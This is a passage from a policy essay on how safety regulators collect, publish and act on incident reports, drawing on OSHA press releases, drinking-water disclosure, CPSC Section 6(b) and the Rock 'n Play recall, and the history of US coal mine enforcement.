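The less likely an agency is to detect an event, the more it must cut the penalty to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose an official has an even chance of noticing that a factory has not filed a form, and the fine is $100,000. Silence costs the factory $50,000 on average, so halving the fine for factories that report makes reporting no more expensive than silence. Now suppose a pilot comes too close to another aircraft, and the FAA has one chance in a hundred of learning about it. If losing her licence for a month would cost her $20,000, silence costs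 her $200 on average, and the FAA would have to cut the penalty by 99 per cent to make her indifferent. Hiring inspectors would not raise the chance of detection much, because they would have to be in the cockpit. For an event like this, an agency can do little except remove almost all of the penalty for those who report.

Near collisions are not entirely hidden, though, because they usually involve two crews and often a controller. After 1971 a crew that had done nothing wrong could still report the other aircraft without much fear, yet the total number of reports fell by 86 per cent. Few pilots may have been certain that they had done nothing wrong. Pilots may also have kept quiet to protect each other, since a report protected everyone involved while the immunity lasted, but afterwards it could lead to a colleague losing her licence.

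Some violations are at least as well hidden as near misses. If a laboratory technician invents a test result or a factory empties a tank into a river at midnight, an inspector may never know. Companies that used the Audit Policy disclosed paperwork failures more often than illegal emissions. By contrast, a near miss on a railway may leave a record in the signalling equipment even if nobody broke a rule. The threat of enforcement therefore depends mostly on whether evidence exists that the reporter does not control. It also depends on whether the event counts as a violation or a near miss, because somebody must have the power to penalise it.

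The model fits the pattern, but the evidence does not prove that the chance of detection explains it. The environmental studies concern companies facing civil fines, while the aviation cases concern individuals who could lose a licence or face prosecution. People may respond differently to those threats even when the chance of detection is the same. None of the studies varied that chance while holding everything else constant.

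### More safety or more paper

Reports may increase because people have become more honest, because danger has increased, or because people file them to protect themselves, as some pilots may have done with NASA's forms.

Reports also cost money to process. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, each confession saves the agency a possible inspection, but the agency has to handle every confession and collect every payment. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000, the agency inspects one silent firm in ten, and handling a case costs $3,000. Each confession then saves an average of $2,000 in inspections. Without self-reporting, the agency would handle cases for only a tenth of violators, at an average cost of $300 per violator. If every violator confesses, that cost rises by $2,700 to the full $3,000, so the agency loses $700 on each confession. For trivial violations, the agency may do better not to invite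 reports.

That calculation treats a report only as an admission of wrongdoing. Kaplow and Shavell mention briefly that early news of a toxic spill may also help limit the damage. The whole purpose of reporting a near miss is to prevent harm, so the report's value depends on whether someone learns from it and changes something. Toffel and Short measured a reduction in pollution releases, although they could not show that disclosure caused it. The figures on Denmark, the Netherlands and the FAA's immunity cover only the number of reports, not accidents.

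Beyond some point, more reports of the same kind may add little. The Civil Aeronautics Board ended its voluntary programme because three years of near-collision reports had shown nearly the same conditions each time, and it expected further statistics to do the same. On that reasoning, the FAA could have learned almost as much from 231 reports in 1972 as from 1,620, if the pilots who stopped reporting had been a random selection. But pilots who had made mistakes had the most reason to stop, and only they could explain why they had made them.

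## Does publicity make firms safer, or less candid?

Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about being named in an agency press release than about paying a fine, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy. Publicity can therefore be a penalty, and an agency with no power to issue fines may still frighten the firms that report to it. Economists have measured how much safer publicity made workplaces and water supplies, but they know less about how much it makes firms withhold information.

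### OSHA's press releases

In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had little chance to negotiate penalties just below it.

Johnson (2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson compared what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same area and sector as each kind of employer. Accidents and complaints trigger many inspections, which could have distorted the comparison, so he checked that the result held for inspections OSHA had planned in advance.

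The regional offices did not follow the rule closely, so Johnson had to adjust for that. In Johnson (2017), an earlier version of *Regulation by Shaming*, a penalty above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points. Inspectors then found 0.45 fewer violations per visit at similar workplaces within five kilometres. If the releases caused the whole drop, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per visit (0.45 ÷ 0.26), or 73 per cent of the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36.

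The effect faded with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports a reduction of about 36 per cent within ten kilometres and 30 per cent within fifty. Workplaces in other sectors did not change. Serious accidents also fell near employers just above the cutoff, where OSHA made 47 per cent fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Such accidents are rare, so that estimate is less certain. Fear of publicity might also have led a few employers not to report an accident, though a death is hard to hide.

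Earlier research had found that an inspection led to at most 48 per cent fewer violations when inspectors returned to the same workplace, so reading about a neighbour's inspection seems to have had a larger effect than being inspected. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. His 2017 estimate was at least 40, but it excluded workplaces more than five kilometres away, which probably accounts for much of the difference. By either estimate, a press release costs far less than the inspections needed to match it. OSHA could not replace inspections with press releases, however, because each release describes what an inspector found.

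Publicity also worked only where its audience had some power over the employer. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that employers did not improve where unions were weak. Johnson argues that workers use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and that unions make those demands harder for employers to refuse. Customers may matter too, since Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about it. In slides from 2022, Johnson added that the effect was larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

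OSHA's inspectors found these violations themselves, so an employer could not have avoided the press release by telling the agency less. The study is therefore strong evidence for publishing inspectors' findings, but very little evidence for publishing information that firms volunteer.

### Annual reports on drinking water

In 1996 Congress required every community water system in the United States to produce an annual report on its water, including any violations of drinking water standards. The first reports covered 1998. Systems serving 500 or fewer people only had to provide the report on request. Larger systems had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those serving 10,000 or more had to mail it to their customers.

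In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) matched similar systems on either side of these thresholds and compared their records before and after the change. Disclosure cut violations of the health standards by about 33 per cent, and the effect lasted at least the four years they studied. Whether a system had to disclose mattered more than how it disclosed. In an earlier study of Massachusetts alone, Bennear and Olmstead had found that total violations fell by 30 to 44 per cent.

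It is not clear why the reports worked. Almost every water system is a local monopoly, so unhappy customers cannot switch suppliers. Political pressure is also an unlikely cause, because systems responded similarly whatever their customers' incomes or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that systems learned about their own failings by compiling the reports. If so, a report that only the regulator saw might have achieved some of the same improvement.

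Water systems, unlike the employers in Johnson's study, can influence what the record shows. Bennear and other colleagues had earlier found that some systems in Massachusetts chose their samples strategically to avoid detecting a violation. Checking for this nationally would have meant reading paper files for more than 46,000 systems. GAO also estimated that state officials failed to pass on about a quarter of health violations to the federal database. Some of the 33 per cent could therefore reflect less candour rather than cleaner water. Baker and colleagues did rule out the possibility that systems were killing microbes by adding more disinfectant, which would have created more of the by-products that may cause cancer.

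### Consulting the firm before naming its product

The clearest sign that publicity can silence people still comes from Denmark, where the number of aviation safety reports halved after the freedom of information law exposed them. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if a product may be seriously hazardous, often before they know exactly what went wrong. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act tries to avoid discouraging these reports by limiting what the CPSC may tell the public.

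The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* restricts how the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes information about a product when the public could "ascertain readily" who made it. The CPSC must generally send the manufacturer a summary at least 15 days before publication and give it a chance to comment. The CPSC must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. If the manufacturer says the information is inaccurate and the CPSC still wants to publish it, the CPSC must give at least five more days' notice, and the manufacturer can ask a federal court to block publication.

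A manufacturer's own hazard report gets more protection. The CPSC may publish it only if:

- it has issued a formal complaint that the product is a substantial hazard;
- it has accepted a written settlement in place of a complaint;
- the manufacturer agrees; or
- it publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure with less than the usual notice.

The exceptions include products that the CPSC has good reason to think break a safety rule and products it has asked a court to treat as imminently hazardous.

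The Toy Association's *Comment on Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b)* (2023) defends the section as a counterweight to the reporting duty, because companies that must report before they can check the facts will sometimes report errors. The association, which represents toy makers and sellers, also warns that the CPSC could blame a company for a child's injury caused by a counterfeit of its toy. It denies that 6(b) is a gag rule, arguing that the CPSC can already act quickly in urgent cases.

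In *Delay and Secrecy*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Gregg (2019) calls for the repeal of 6(b). He argues that the process delays warnings and gives companies a virtual veto, and that no other federal health and safety regulator has to follow a similar one. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that 6(b) also covers freedom of information requests, so journalists and watchdog groups get little information about particular products and struggle to judge whether the CPSC is doing its job.

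"Veto" overstates the manufacturer's legal power, since a court can block publication only if the CPSC has failed to take the reasonable steps that 6(b) requires. But a small agency that expects a lawsuit may decide not to publish even if nobody sues. The argument that 6(b) encourages candour is weaker than it would be for a voluntary system, because a manufacturer that hides a hazard is already breaking the law. Secrecy probably matters most in borderline cases, where a manager could persuade herself that the duty to report had not yet begun.

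### The Rock 'n Play

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held babies at a thirty-degree angle, in October 2009. It sold 4.7 million, and more than fifty babies died using them. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's staff report *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) found that the company and the CPSC both knew of deaths or injuries as early as 2012. The CPSC first told Fisher-Price in February 2018 that it thought the product unsafe. Its staff had counted 15 deaths by around then.

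In May 2018 the CPSC issued an alert about inclined sleepers that named no product, according to Public Citizen's *Submitted Testimony on Infant Product Safety Protections*. The agency did not name Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play until 5 April 2019. By then its staff had accidentally sent unredacted data on the deaths to the magazine Consumer Reports, which told the CPSC and Fisher-Price that it would publish. Fisher-Price decided on a recall within days. House staff found documents showing that neither the company nor the CPSC had been planning one.

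The staff blamed 6(b) for the silence, since the CPSC faced slow and costly litigation if it named the product without consent. That may explain the eleven months, but not why the CPSC took six years to raise a concern. The CPSC also did not use its power to publish a finding that safety required a faster warning, which supports the Toy Association's point that the law left it some discretion. The case still counts heavily against secrecy, because the regulator already had the information and private discussions with the company had not taken the product off the market, while publicity did so in about a week.

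In 2014 and 2023 the CPSC proposed loosening its regulation on 6(b), partly by exempting information that was already public. It withdrew both proposals in August 2025, according to its *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025). Only Congress can repeal Section 6(b) itself. Three members introduced a bill to do so in April 2021, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Anti-Secrecy Legislation Would Untie Hands of Nation’s Product Safety Regulators* (2021), but 6(b) remains law.

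### Nuclear plants and the Critical Mass ruling

American nuclear companies chose to keep their plants' safety ratings private. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts to inspect each plant and gives the rating privately to the company that runs it. INPO also studies mishaps and circulates the lessons to other plants. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so the companies have a strong reason to help each other improve.

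The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave its reports on mishaps to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the NRC did not pass them on. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a Public Citizen campaign, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

Under a test from 1974, information that firms gave the government was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get similar information in future, or would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information that firms are compelled to provide. It adopted an easier test for information they volunteer, which is confidential if the supplier would not customarily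 release it to the public. The judges reasoned that if the government releases what firms tell it, those required to report will still do so, though their reports may get worse, while volunteers can stop.

The campaigners objected that the NRC could have demanded the reports, so an agency and an industry could agree to call a report voluntary in order to hide it. The court answered that nothing in the Act obliges an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and would have kept the 1974 test. The objection still has force, because the ruling gave regulators a reason to request reports that they could have required.

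The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about individual stores' food stamp revenue. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is required. Since 2016, to withhold information, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Judges have disagreed about what counts as such harm for business information.

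This makes it easier for firms to keep even required reports secret. A legislature that wants the public to see such reports can no longer rely on the Freedom of Information Act, and should require publication in the same law that requires the reports.

### Publishing part of the record

An agency can release part of the safety information it collects. Two useful tests of a partial release are whether outsiders can tell if the agency is doing its job and whether people can recognise a firm that the agency has not named.

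Anonymised annual summaries, which California has chosen for AI developers' incident reports, do poorly in a small industry at both making firms safer and keeping them candid. Readers can see whether the number of reports rose, but not whether officials ignored a serious one. An agency could improve the summaries by stating how many reports led to an inspection or a repair, and how long each took.

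The summary may still expose a firm. Suppose three firms reported nine incidents between them. A firm that reported two knows that its rivals reported seven, and if one rival has publicly admitted to three, the other must have reported four. Statistical agencies often withhold totals that come from so few firms, but then there may be nothing left to publish. A description of an incident can also identify a firm if no other firm uses the equipment described.

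People outside the industry may also guess the wrong firm. The Toy Association complained that a warning about a whole product category could lead the public to suspect a company that does not make the product. Rivals and insurers can often work out which firm an anonymous summary describes, while a parent reading about "inclined sleepers" may not realise that she owns one. Withholding the firm's name can therefore leave consumers unwarned even when it fails to protect the firm.

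With delayed release, the agency eventually publishes the reports with the firms' names. The Federal Reserve does this about two years after a bank borrows from the discount window, its emergency lending facility. Outsiders can then compare what officials knew with what they did. If the CPSC had published its files on that schedule, a reporter could have learned in 2014 about the Rock 'n Play incidents of 2012. But the count of deaths from early 2018 would have come out in 2020, after the recall. Delayed release is therefore better for checking on an agency than for warning customers. Because the firm is eventually named, delay makes it more candid only if it expects the lawsuits and lost sales to be smaller by then.

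Another option is to publish findings but not the reports behind them. The Bureau of Corporations worked roughly this way, with the president deciding what to release. Readers can judge the reasoning in a published finding but cannot see which reports never led to one, so someone with full access has to check. The Consumer Product Safety Act does not allow the CPSC to withhold information from congressional committees, yet the House committee opened its investigation in August 2019, after press reports about the deaths. A routine audit would not depend on press reports. A finding detailed enough to help other firms will often identify the firm it came from.

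An agency could also go further than the Institute of Medicine proposed and publish the required reports themselves, while keeping voluntary reports of near misses secret. Outsiders could then compare the deaths that firms reported with the orders the agency issued. They could not see how the agency handled near misses, so an auditor would have to check that. Firms named in required reports would not be anonymous, but firms in a small industry could still report near misses freely, because the agency would not publish even a summary of them. The weakness is that a firm would have a reason to record a serious event as a near miss to avoid publicity, and the agency would need inspectors, or employees willing to talk, to find out.

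## What goes wrong when the functions are joined, and when they are divided?

In American coal mining, one federal agency gained the three functions one at a time. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910 with power only to study and advise. In 1941 Congress let it inspect mines and publish its findings, and in 1952 gave it some enforcement powers. The government put enforcement in a separate office in 1973, and Congress moved enforcement to another department in 1977. Deaths in mines are hard to hide, so the results of these changes are easier to track than in most industries.

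### Advice, then publicity

Coal mining killed an average of about 2,100 people a year in the ten years before the Bureau opened, based on *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which enforces American mine safety law today. Congress told the Bureau, part of the Department of the Interior, to investigate mining methods and how to prevent accidents, but the statute denied its staff "any right or authority" to inspect or supervise mines. Federal engineers could go underground only if the owner agreed, and they could not publicise what they found there, according to an earlier House report quoted in the Senate Committee on Human Resources' *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* (1977).

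An owner therefore risked little by inviting an engineer in, but the owner of a dangerous mine could choose not to. The 1941 law ended that choice by letting inspectors enter any coal mine, although the House report stressed that the bill was "not regulatory in any sense". The Bureau had to publish what its inspectors learned and report it to Congress, with any recommendations for new laws (Bureau of Mines, 1943). The Massachusetts railroad commissioners had used much the same powers seventy years earlier.

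Deaths fell from an average of 1.5 per million hours worked in 1932–41 to 1.2 in 1942–51. *Federal Coal Mine Inspection* (Harrington, 1946) reported a material drop in the fatal accident rate under the 1941 Act, and a statistical study, *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (Lewis-Beck and Alford, 1980), found that the Act significantly reduced the death rate. These findings support publicity without enforcement, but the Act introduced inspection and publication together. A manager might have fixed a fan because an inspector pointed it out, even if no one read the published report.

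The improvement stopped in 1947. That year Congress asked mine operators and state agencies how far they had followed the Bureau's recommendations, and they reported 33 per cent compliance. Seven states did not cooperate at all, so the true figure may have been lower. In 1951 an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners. When President Truman signed a new law the next year, he said that disasters had often followed "repeated and unheeded warnings" from inspectors who had no authority to enforce their advice (Truman Library, 1952).

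### What enforcement added

Under the 1952 Act, inspectors could issue notices of violation and order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. According to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, operators could face a civil penalty for defying such an order, but not simply for breaking a safety standard. The Act also exempted mines with fewer than 15 workers underground and covered only the causes of major disasters, such as explosions and floods.

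Truman pointed out that disasters of those kinds had accounted for about 7 per cent of coal mining deaths in the previous twenty years. In 1969 the Interior Secretary told Congress that the death rate from major disasters had fallen by about half since the Act. Halving those deaths would reduce all coal mining deaths by only about 3.5 per cent, too little to show clearly in the total. That may be why Lewis-Beck and Alford reported significant effects for the laws of 1941 and 1969 but not for this one.

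The House Committee on Education and Labor's *Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* (1969) includes figures that the Bureau's director, John O'Leary, gave Congress on mines' compliance with two sets of rules. His inspectors checked for both, but they could enforce only the Act's provisions and could only recommend those in a wider safety code. Operators complied with nearly all of the enforceable rules. Large mines complied with about 65 per cent of the code on average, while small mines complied with 33 per cent in one state and as little as 7 per cent in another.

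O'Leary was asking for more power, so he may have overstated the gap in compliance between the two sets of rules, and the rules in the code may have cost more to follow. But the gap is wide, and ignorance does not explain it well, since the same inspectors explained both sets. Some mines owned by steel companies complied with as much as 90 per cent of the code, so some firms follow good advice without the threat of enforcement. The Bureau could do little about the firms that did not.

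An explosion near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968. The Coal Act of 1969 required at least four unannounced inspections a year at each underground mine and introduced fines for breaking safety standards. According to Coal Age (2012), the fines collected each year rose from $100,000 in 1970 to more than $8.5 million by 1976.

| Period | Federal powers over coal mines | Deaths per million hours worked |
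|---|---|---|
| 1932–41 | Research and advice; entry with the owner's permission | 1.5 |
| 1942–51 | Inspection and publication | 1.2 |
| 1966–69 | Orders covering some hazards; no fines for breaking a standard | 1.06 |
| 1970–72 | Orders and fines, all within the Bureau of Mines | 0.81 |
| 1973–76 | The same powers, in a separate office of the same department | 0.46 |
| 2019–25 | Enforcement in the Department of Labor | 0.08 |

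The first two figures come from O'Leary's testimony. The next three are simple averages of yearly rates that the Senate committee published, and the last is an average converted from MSHA's *At A Glance Data FY 1978-2025*. The agencies did not always count workers the same way, so small differences between the periods mean little.

Hours worked matter here because the industry was shrinking. Coal mining deaths fell from 643 in 1950 to 203 in 1969, but the number of miners fell by nearly three-quarters, so the death rate rose slightly, from 1.3 to 1.5 per 1,000 miners.

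Metal and nonmetallic mines provide a rough check on the effect of the 1969 Act. The same department oversaw them, but under a weaker law with no fines and only one required inspection a year underground. Between 1966–69 and 1973–76, the average death rate fell by 57 per cent in coal mines and 11 per cent in the others. Coal started from a much higher rate and had easier improvements to make, so the Act probably does not account for the whole difference. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the extra inspections.

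Economists disagreed about whether the Act deserved any credit for the fall in deaths. *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (Henderson, 1976) found that the Act had no effect on fatal injuries, made coal more expensive and sped up the closure of small mines. Henderson compared actual death rates with predicted ones only up to 1973, and the rate kept falling after that. *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983), which covered more years, found no decline in the death rate among underground miners from 1950 to 1969 and a significant one from 1970 to 1980. It also linked a rise in deaths in the early 1980s to looser rules and fewer inspectors. Together with the compliance figures, these findings make a fairly strong case that enforcement saved lives.

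### Moving enforcement away from coal production

The Interior Department also wanted the country to produce more coal and metal. Ordering workers out of a mine stops production, so unions and members of Congress suspected that the department would not press its inspectors to do it. Three disasters in 1972 strengthened their case. At Buffalo Creek, a coal waste dam burst and killed 125 people while federal officials questioned whether they had authority over the dam. Fires killed 91 miners at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho and nine at Blacksville.

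The next year the Interior Secretary moved enforcement from the Bureau to a new office in the same department, the Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (MESA). The stated aim was to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. But the coal death rate had already fallen from 1.05 per million hours in 1970 to 0.62 in 1972, while the Bureau still had all the functions. The conflict between its missions had not prevented rapid improvement once inspectors had stronger powers, though the rate might have fallen faster without that conflict.

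In March 1976 two methane explosions at the Scotia mine killed 23 miners and three federal inspectors. According to the Senate committee, the Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (MESA) had failed to detect and deal with chronically poor ventilation there. The same month, President Ford had to decide whether to support moving MESA to the Department of Labor. *Should the Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration be Transferred from the Department* (Connor and Lynn, 1976) records the arguments he received.

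The Labor Department said moving MESA from Interior to Labor would remove the conflict of missions and end Labor's jurisdictional disputes with MESA. The Interior Department answered that MESA was already separate from the Bureau, and that the move would cut it off from the Bureau's safety research. Mining companies wanted MESA to give more technical help and fewer fines for minor violations, while unions wanted it to cite more violations and punish them more severely. Ford's budget office thought MESA relied too much on enforcement and did too little to bring companies, unions and states together. Ford kept MESA in the Interior Department.

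Congress disagreed. In a 1977 report that MSHA has republished, a House committee noted that studies had linked a push for production with more deaths and injuries. That June, the Senate voted 58 to 25 against leaving enforcement with the Interior Department, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 226*. The new law turned MESA into MSHA and placed it under the Secretary of Labor.

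The death rate shows no clear change in trend at the transfer. It fell from 0.87 per 1,000 coal miners in 1973 to 0.59 in 1977, dipped to 0.41 in 1978 and was back at 0.61 in 1981. MSHA credits the 1977 Act with a sharp drop in deaths. The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources* argues that there is no reliable evidence the Act made mines safer. Mining has become far safer since then, but the death rate began falling years before the transfer, and mining methods have changed a great deal in half a century. The 1977 Act also extended tougher rules to metal mines, so even a sudden improvement would not have shown that the change of department caused it.

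The transfer set out in OpenJurist's *30 USC 961* moved the enforcement powers and the training academy to the Labor Department but left safety research with Interior. The miners' union and the coal industry's association had both wanted the Bureau to keep the research. By 1995 the Bureau was a research agency that fewer people depended on, and the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, although the Senate wanted to keep funding it, according to the Roanoke Times.

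The reforms separated enforcement from the promotion of mining but not from cooperation, because MSHA both trained miners and fined their employers. A company that told an MSHA inspector about a weak roof was still telling the agency that could penalise it.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department made a similar change by breaking up the Minerals Management Service, which was responsible for offshore drilling. Van Loo recounts that the department divided the work among three new bodies, for energy management, safety enforcement and revenue, and has since doubled the number of offshore inspectors. If offshore drilling became safer, the extra inspectors may have contributed as much as the new structure. The reorganisation did not solve the reporting problem, since the new safety regulator soon needed SafeOCS to collect near-miss reports.

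### Southwest Airlines and the friendly supervisor

The Bureau of Mines had friendly relations with companies but too little power. In the Southwest Airlines case of 2008, the FAA had plenty of power, but a friendly supervisor there did not use it. Southwest voluntarily disclosed to the supervisor that it had aircraft overdue for inspection, and the disclosure shielded the aircraft from enforcement.

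The FAA's conditions for leniency, including an immediate stop to the violation and a lasting repair, were meant to prevent this, but the local FAA office decided how strictly to enforce them. A supervisor who valued a good relationship with the airline could accept the disclosure without making sure the airline fixed the problem.

A third-party collector such as NASA would not have solved this, because it could not have grounded the aircraft or told the FAA which airline they belonged to. A better safeguard would be for the supervisor to receive the disclosure, someone else at the FAA to decide whether it qualifies for leniency, and a third official to check that the airline has done the work. Publishing how many disclosures each office accepted, and how long the repairs took, would also help outsiders notice an office that accepted every one.

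The Southwest case complicates one of the best-known arguments for joint powers. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite claim that firms cooperate with an agency because it can credibly threaten orders and penalties if they refuse. O'Leary's figures fit this claim well, since mines followed nearly all the rules that inspectors could enforce and far fewer of those they could not. At Southwest, the FAA had every legal power it needed, but its threat had little credibility while the official who would have to use those powers was on the airline's side.

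A stronger objection is that the power to escalate does little to bring out near misses that only the firm's own staff saw. It affects what a firm does after an inspector has found the weak roof or the missed inspection. Mine inspectors could walk through the mine and look for themselves, so they did not depend much on the owner's candour.

### Lawyers in the examination room

Too much enthusiasm for enforcement can also damage cooperation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sends examiners into banks and other lenders to check whether these firms follow consumer law. For a time it also sent enforcement lawyers to these examinations, but later stopped.

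The practice let enforcement lawyers hear a bank's explanations at first hand and judge whether they would stand up in court, and it meant the agency did not have to collect the same documents twice. But an examiner depends on employees who answer questions freely and mention problems she has not asked about. With an enforcement lawyer in the room, a sensible bank would bring its own lawyers and tell its staff to answer only what they are asked. The bank would still have to hand over the same records, so the agency's main loss would be the explanations needed to understand them.

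Van Loo, who served on the team that set up the CFPB, calls examiners and inspectors "regulatory monitors." He compares them to police officers on patrol and agency lawyers to prosecutors. Monitors regularly collect private information from firms without suspecting them of wrongdoing. Because their main job is gathering information, he thinks they fit a cooperative style of regulation better than lawyers do, and he warns against treating the two groups as one.

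His own findings complicate any plan that treats monitors as harmless advisers. In many agencies, monitors investigate violations, submit formal charges and reach settlements worth millions of dollars. They can also raise a firm's costs without opening a case, by inspecting it more often and more thoroughly. Some ask a firm to change its internal procedures even when its conduct was not clearly illegal. An agency could therefore exclude lawyers entirely and still leave firms afraid to talk.

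Van Loo also points out that the public mostly cannot see monitors' decisions and that courts often cannot review them. This is the best reason to keep lawyers involved at some stage. The supervisor who oversaw Southwest was such a monitor, and a lawyer who had reviewed his files might have asked why overdue aircraft were still flying. The CFPB's change of practice still allows this kind of review, because lawyers can read an examiner's findings afterwards without accompanying her while she collects them.

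### What a separate regulator cannot see

The English health system separates investigation from regulation. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates confidentially but cannot order a hospital to change anything. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), can act, but it may not know what the investigators have heard.

Suppose a nurse tells an HSSIB investigator that staff on her ward routinely silence the heart monitors at night because false alarms wake the patients. The investigator can write a report that helps every hospital with the same monitors, but it may take months and need not name the ward. Meanwhile the CQC is choosing which hospitals to inspect, and it has no reason to choose this one. If a patient dies there, the family will learn that the CQC could have stopped the danger but didn't know about it, although HSSIB did.

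The merger of the two bodies was still a proposal when members of parliament took evidence on it in June 2026. The merger by itself would not help the nurse's patients, because the planned firewall would still keep her account from the regulator. It could therefore cause the loss of trust that the HSSIB fears without giving the regulator the information.

An exception like the one in OSHA's advice programme, for employers that fail to remove an imminent danger, would deal with the worst cases. It would not apply to a hospital that dealt with the silenced alarms as soon as the investigator raised them. Deciding what counts as imminent would be difficult, though, and if investigators read the word broadly, staff will start to treat every interview as an inspection.

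In 2004, Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considered separating advice from enforcement. Small firms had told it that they did not ask for advice because they feared that enforcement would follow. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Dividing Could Conquer* (2004), HSE considered the change partly because more than 90 per cent of British businesses employed fewer than ten people. It also warned that complete separation would need new legislation and might cost more than it was worth. The magazine's editor wanted a similar division in the United States but conceded that politicians could then cut off money for enforcement.

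Another risk is that the small firms most afraid of an inspector may also be the most likely to ignore an adviser. Small coal mines had by far the worst record of following rules that inspectors could not enforce, though some of their owners may have lacked money rather than goodwill. HSE's consultation could show that more small firms would seek advice if it were separate from enforcement, but not that they would act on it.

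### Gaps and overlaps between agencies

Dividing the functions leads firms and officials to argue about where the boundaries are. At Buffalo Creek, the mining agency doubted that a dam outside the mine was its responsibility. After 1970, mining companies had to deal with both MESA and OSHA, which sometimes had inconsistent standards for the same hazard. The two agencies signed an agreement in 1974 to settle who covered what, but they were still disputing it two years later, and each could reasonably say that a particular problem belonged to the other.

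Overlaps between agencies burden companies with duplicate forms and inspections, while gaps leave the public exposed to hazards that neither agency addresses. It is hard to reduce both, because the simplest way to avoid missing a hazard is to make two agencies responsible for it. A law can do better by naming the agency that must act when responsibility is unclear. It can also require the other agency to pass on what it knows about an immediate danger.

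Minzner (2015), in *Should Agencies Enforce?*, would separate enforcement from rule-writing, which few governments have tried. Most American agencies that write rules for an industry also penalise firms that break them, and Congress usually assumes that officials who know an industry will be good at enforcing its rules. Congress used this argument in 1972 when it gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission a power it had originally lacked, to bring discrimination cases against employers. Minzner replies that enforcement is a separate skill, because deciding whom to charge, how much to demand and when to reward a cooperative witness takes much the same judgment in banking as in nuclear power. Federal criminal law already separates the two roles, since the Justice Department prosecutes every kind of crime but writes none of the statutes.

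He gives two further reasons to doubt specialist agencies. They are exposed to political pressure, so they may enforce too little in quiet years, when the industry has the most influence, and too much after a scandal. They also control only their own penalties. A firm deciding whether to settle or report will also consider private lawsuits and other regulators, which the agency may overlook when it sets its terms. The history of mine safety partly fits the point about political pressure, because Congress repeatedly strengthened the law after explosions and rarely did so in between.

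Minzner accepts that specialist agencies have advantages. They are closer to firms and can encourage good habits, and they can change an unclear rule instead of suing over it. He therefore favours merging some enforcement arms, such as those of the two main American financial market regulators, rather than moving all enforcement to one body.

For dangerous industries, the best reply to Minzner is that some enforcement decisions are urgent. A mine inspector who finds methane building up has to get people out before a prosecutor in another city could act. Under the Coal Act the inspector could give that order on the spot, but she did not set the fine. She sent her notice to a separate assessment office, which proposed a penalty that the company could contest before a judge. Minzner's argument works reasonably well for the fine, which can wait, but badly for the order. Agencies that want candour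 from firms could likewise let the people who receive reports stop an immediate danger while leaving punishment to others.

### When to expect each failure

Combining the functions in one agency is most likely to discourage firms from sharing information when the agency could not find the same facts by inspection. The risk also grows when the people asking the questions can use the answers in an enforcement case, as the CFPB's lawyers could.

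Leniency is most likely when the official who receives a firm's disclosures also manages the relationship with the firm, and nobody else reads the file. That official has another reason to be lenient if the agency must also increase the industry's output. Moving enforcement to a new department removes the pressure to increase output, but an inspector in the Labor Department can still become just as friendly with a mine manager.

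Separation does the most harm when a hazard is urgent and specific to one site, as with the silenced alarms. Advice without the power to enforce it also works poorly where the repair is expensive and the firm has little reputation to lose, as at the small mines that followed 7 per cent of the code. It works better with firms like the steel companies, which had followed most of the code voluntarily.

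Gaps between agencies are most likely just after a reorganisation, or when the law defines each agency's jurisdiction by type of workplace and a hazard falls between two types. They are easier to prevent than the other failures because a legislature can name one agency to act, which does not require firms to trust anyone.

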